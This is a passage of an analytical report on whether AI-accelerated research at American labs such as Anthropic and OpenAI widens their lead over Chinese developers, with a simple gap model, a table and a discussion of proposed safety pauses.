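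Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, one can no longer argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the company's pace has otherwise stayed the same. The public models alone would still allow that argument.

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. People still direct the work, and AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers told METR they had seen early signs of it doing so.

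Another possible explanation is that Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. After OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, the best ECI scores rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous blogger, notes that OpenAI's models caused this jump and that Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025. If this explanation is right, METR measured Anthropic catching up with OpenAI by using a method that Chinese developers already know. METR credits AI instead, but its reasons are among the evidence it couldn't publish, so outsiders can't settle the question.

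### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence on 22 November. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released figures on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. A model that always gives that token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.51 at 60%. Developers measure this loss before reinforcement learning, so it shows only how good the base model is.

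The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. That is 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the formula above, the typical probability that the models assign to the right token has gone from rising about 2% a year to rising about 17% a year.

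This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are becoming useful seven times as fast. METR researchers noted on 5 December that the loss breaks with its earlier trend, but two indexes of models' abilities, including the ECI, do not. To explain the gap, they suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR calls this a hypothesis in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

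The ratio is also high because the earlier decline was so slow. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary research all at once. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one. If this is right, Chinese developers have one large jump to copy, and OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly again.

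METR's Anthropic study is therefore the better guide to how fast a leader is moving, even though its headline number is much smaller.

### A simple model of the gap

A simple calculation, meant as an illustration rather than a forecast, shows how such an acceleration could affect a follower. It measures ability in months of progress at the old rate. The follower starts seven months behind, which is Epoch AI's long-run average for Chinese models. The leader then speeds up to 1.9 months of progress per month, while the follower stays at 1.

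After a year, the leader has made 12 × 1.9 = 22.8 months of progress and the follower 12, so the leader's advantage has grown from 7 months of progress to 7 + 22.8 − 12 = 17.8. The follower is now 5 months of progress above the leader's starting point, a level the leader reached after 5 / 1.9 = 2.6 months. The backward-looking gap is therefore 12 − 2.6 = 9.4 months. The forward-looking gap is 17.8 months, because the follower needs that long at its own rate to reach the leader's present level.

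If the follower instead repeats everything the leader does exactly seven months later, including the acceleration, it stays seven months behind. But the leader now advances 1.9 times as fast, so the gap in ability settles at 7 × 1.9 = 13.3 months of progress, almost twice what it was.

| What the follower does | Distance after a year (months of progress at the old rate) | Backward-looking gap (months) | Forward-looking gap (months) |
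|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the old rate | 17.8 | 9.4 | 17.8 |
| Speeds up to 1.4 straight away | 13.0 | 6.8 | 9.3 |
| Repeats every step seven months later | 13.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Speeds up to 1.9 straight away | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The backward-looking gap does not widen immediately when a leader speeds up. If the follower stays at the old rate, the gap remains at seven months for the first seven months, because the follower is still working through levels that the leader reached before speeding up. The gap also varies little with the leader's new speed. If the leader moved at 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, the limits of what METR considers plausible, the backward-looking gap after a year would be 8.2 or 10.3 months, while the forward-looking gap would be 10.6 or 31 months.

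A shrinking time gap can also be misleading. If both companies speed up to 1.9, the follower ends up only 3.7 months behind but is no closer in ability. The gap shrinks because both companies now cover the same distance in less time.

This matters for the 2026 estimates, which put Chinese models three to five months behind. If the leaders had sped up to 1.9 times their earlier pace in October 2025 and Chinese developers had not, the gap would have grown to about eight months by July 2026. Kimi K3 was only 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, so Chinese developers have evidently sped up too. If everyone now moves at 1.4 times the earlier pace, METR's figure for all developers, a lead that once took seven months to cover now takes five. Chinese developers may therefore have kept pace with the leaders without getting any closer.

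Other data look worse for the followers. According to scaling01, Anthropic's ECI score was rising by 25 points a year by July if Mythos Preview is included, 1.8 times Moonshot's rate. That ratio is uncertain because Mythos Preview's score was an estimate and had a large effect on the trend. If the ratio holds, Moonshot is closer to the first row of the table than to the last.

### Why the lead could widen

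In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a Chinese article from December, the entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) argues that Chinese models, which have trailed by a stable margin in recent years, may be starting to advance more slowly than American ones. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12th. Qi accepts that the index's October revision partly explains this drop but thinks the new tests revealed a real weakness.

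He thinks several of China's ways of catching up are getting harder at the same time. Export controls limit compute, which Chinese developers increasingly need for reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Agents learn by attempting long software tasks repeatedly, which uses chip time on every attempt. American companies are also making distillation harder. Chinese models trained on Claude's outputs used to improve as Claude did, so Anthropic's progress also helped its followers. If Anthropic blocks distillation and uses Claude more in its own research, each new model will help Anthropic more and its rivals less.

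The scale of the help needed is striking. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much extra research labour it takes to double a company's progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study. The argument goes as follows:

1. Models improve through better methods and through larger training runs. Suppose each normally contributes half. If training compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
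2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling it therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher speed, a company may need about ten times as much labour to maintain it.

Anthropic's employees informally estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's result. Both numbers are rough, and people are often poor judges of their own productivity. But the estimates suggest that a follower would need a lot of help from AI to match even a doubling of research speed.

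That help runs on chips. In the formula based on Ryan Greenblatt's model, a company with as many researchers as its rival but a tenth of the research compute progresses about 35% as fast. That result assumes that both have the same amount of labour. If AI agents did all the work, a company with a tenth of the chips could also run only a tenth as many agents:

relative speed = 0.1^0.55 × 0.1^0.45 = 0.1

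If AI did all the research, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would progress only 10% as fast. This is an extreme case, because people still direct the research and a follower can learn from the leader's results. But the more work AI takes over, the more a shortage of chips also becomes a shortage of researchers. Efficient models would help a follower, since it could run more agents on the same chips.

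Epoch AI made a similar point in April. It thought the gains from AI assistance were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected them to become much larger within a few years. It warned that the gap in ability could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same. METR's findings suggest that this is happening sooner than Epoch expected.

Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, expects further American pressure to raise Chinese companies' costs first, then perhaps encourage Chinese substitutes in the medium term and, much later, a leap in ability. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai warns that pressure could instead entrench the gap if China responds with duplicated projects and inferior substitutes. If AI keeps speeding up the leaders' research, benefits that take many years to arrive may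 be too late to help.

Qi himself doesn't think there is enough evidence that a lasting speed gap has formed. He limits his argument mostly to language models, and thinks Chinese companies may keep their strengths in video, robotics and other fields close to industry.

### Why followers could keep up

Followers can also use AI to speed up their research. According to scaling01, K3 and Fable 5 were the best models at writing fast GPU kernels in July. If a model of a given ability speeds up research equally at every company, a company whose models are four months behind gets the boost the leader got four months ago, provided it can run as many copies. It would then repeat the leader's acceleration with a delay, as in the third row of the table.

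Chinese researchers can also use American models, as they did for ASI-Arch, so a follower that can't build the best research assistant may still be able to pay for access to it. That access is unreliable, since Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. A public model may also be months older than the one the leader's own researchers use.

Knowing what works is valuable to a follower however fast the leader is. Suppose a leader tests 100 ideas and finds five that improve its models. A follower that learns which five can skip the other 95 experiments and spend its compute on adapting the successful ones. AI speeds up the leader's 100 experiments, but it also helps the follower with its five. This is why adding reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 was cheap once DeepSeek knew what to do.

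Followers can learn about such ideas from papers, open-weight models and new employees. Chinese developers publish a lot, so they at least learn from each other, as Moonshot did when it used DeepSeek's attention method. Someone who moves from an American company to a Chinese one, as Yao did, may know which approaches failed, information that companies rarely publish. But most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, according to Epoch AI.

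The leader may also slow down. Cotra argues that because human staff numbers grow at roughly the old rate, AI has to keep adding more and more labour just to maintain the higher speed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the cycle into three stages: better models provide more research labour, more labour produces more useful research, and more research produces better models. He thinks recent progress makes the first stage look much stronger than he had believed.

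The second stage remains doubtful because agents may come up with ideas faster than a company can test them. Davidson is convinced by Anthropic's doubling that a shortage of compute for experiments doesn't stop the acceleration immediately, but he thinks it could later. Some methods may also work only in larger training runs, in which case more labour can't replace more chips. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it couldn't publish the details.

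A compute bottleneck would slow the leader, but a company with a tenth of the leader's chips would probably reach its own limit earlier. Followers would gain more from diminishing returns caused by a lack of good ideas, because the leader would struggle to find new methods while followers could still copy the old ones.

Even then, a temporary acceleration would have lasting effects. If the leader in the simple model returned to a rate of 1 after a year and the follower stayed at 1 throughout, the distance would remain at 17.8 months of progress. The backward-looking gap would keep rising until it also reached 17.8 months. The follower would have to go through the same acceleration to close the distance that the leader's acceleration added.

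### What a proven path means here

Yao's claim covers methods that are known to work, so how far it applies depends on what the leaders have proven. When OpenAI announced o1, it proved that a reasoning model was possible, and competitors could soon test one. METR's report provides some evidence that a company can use AI to improve its models much faster, but very little detail that would help competitors do the same.

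Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but can't describe them publicly. Anthropic evidently thinks that competitors could use this information.

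A follower can buy a product and test it as often as it likes. Huawei took apart a telephone switch, UBS took apart a BYD car, and a company with enough accounts can collect millions of Claude's answers. But Anthropic's research process isn't for sale, and Claude's answers reveal hardly any of it. The process includes internal software, records of failed experiments, ways of checking AI agents' work, and decisions about which ideas deserve more chips. Similarly, a rival can't learn how a chip factory keeps its yields high by examining the finished chips.

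Even people with access find it hard to measure how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just under twofold and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of Anthropic's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. If Anthropic was unsure how much AI was helping, an outside competitor will find it even harder to work out which parts of the process matter.

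The process also changes with each new model. A company whose agents can work alone for an hour has to divide up and check the work differently from one whose agents can work alone for a week. By the time a follower has reconstructed how Anthropic worked in October 2026, Anthropic may work differently. Solar companies, by contrast, could copy a production line that stayed useful for years.

Followers don't necessarily need to copy the process, however. American companies sell their coding agents, and everyone knows roughly how to use agents to write code and run experiments. MiniMax already lets its models do part of this work. Chinese companies might develop a different process that works just as well, much as DeepSeek found its own way to train a reasoning model. They would then have to work out for themselves how to organise research. The leaders' success would be their only guide, which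 is a weaker kind of proven path than the one Yao described.

### Models that the leaders keep to themselves

A leader that withholds a finished model hides part of its lead, and it hides more the faster it progresses. If it progresses 1.9 times as fast as before, keeping a model private for three months hides up to 5.7 months of progress at the old rate.

Withholding a model can also increase the real gap. A release shows followers what is possible, gives them a product to study and may give them a better research assistant. If the follower in the simple model always needs seven months from a release to match it, delaying the release by three months puts the follower ten months behind. At the leader's new rate, the gap in ability would grow from 13.3 to 19 months of progress. The leader's researchers can keep using the private model during the delay.

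A leader that keeps its models private, though, loses revenue that could pay for chips and gets less feedback from customers. Some customers may switch to Chinese models that are as good as anything else they can buy. The leader can avoid some of these losses by selling its best model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but each additional customer is another possible source of leaks.

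### Proposals to slow the leaders down

Some American AI companies have proposed slowing down for safety reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so in September 2026, arguing that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. In November, Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss to measure companies' progress. As Kaplan explains, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each company wouldn't cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

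Followers would gain time if only the leaders stopped at such a limit. Suppose the leader in the simple model waits for three months while a follower seven months behind keeps repeating the leader's earlier steps. The follower is then four months behind, and the distance between them falls from 13.3 to 7.6 months of progress. The follower can move quickly up to the limit because the leader has already shown that this level is possible. Beyond it, the follower would have no public model to learn from and would have to take the kind of risk that Yao said Chinese researchers tend to avoid.

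While the leader waits at a limit on pretraining loss, it could still use reinforcement learning to make its models much better at research, since Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. It could also test new pretraining methods in small experiments and apply all of them once it is allowed to continue, much as gw believes OpenAI did in 2026. The gap between the leader and its followers would then narrow during the pause and widen again soon afterwards. A limit that also covered the use of AI in research would prevent more of this, but to enforce it, outsiders would have to inspect a process that companies are trying to hide.

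Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the loss figures to measure progress together gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. The figures don't reveal OpenAI's methods, but a Chinese developer can learn from them that much better base models are possible, which may persuade it to spend more on pretraining.

If Chinese companies accepted the same limits on AI development as the leading companies, they could reach each limit but not pass it, and the leaders could wait without fear of being overtaken. If Chinese companies didn't accept the limits, the lead would shrink with every month of waiting, and a company only three to five months ahead could not wait for long.
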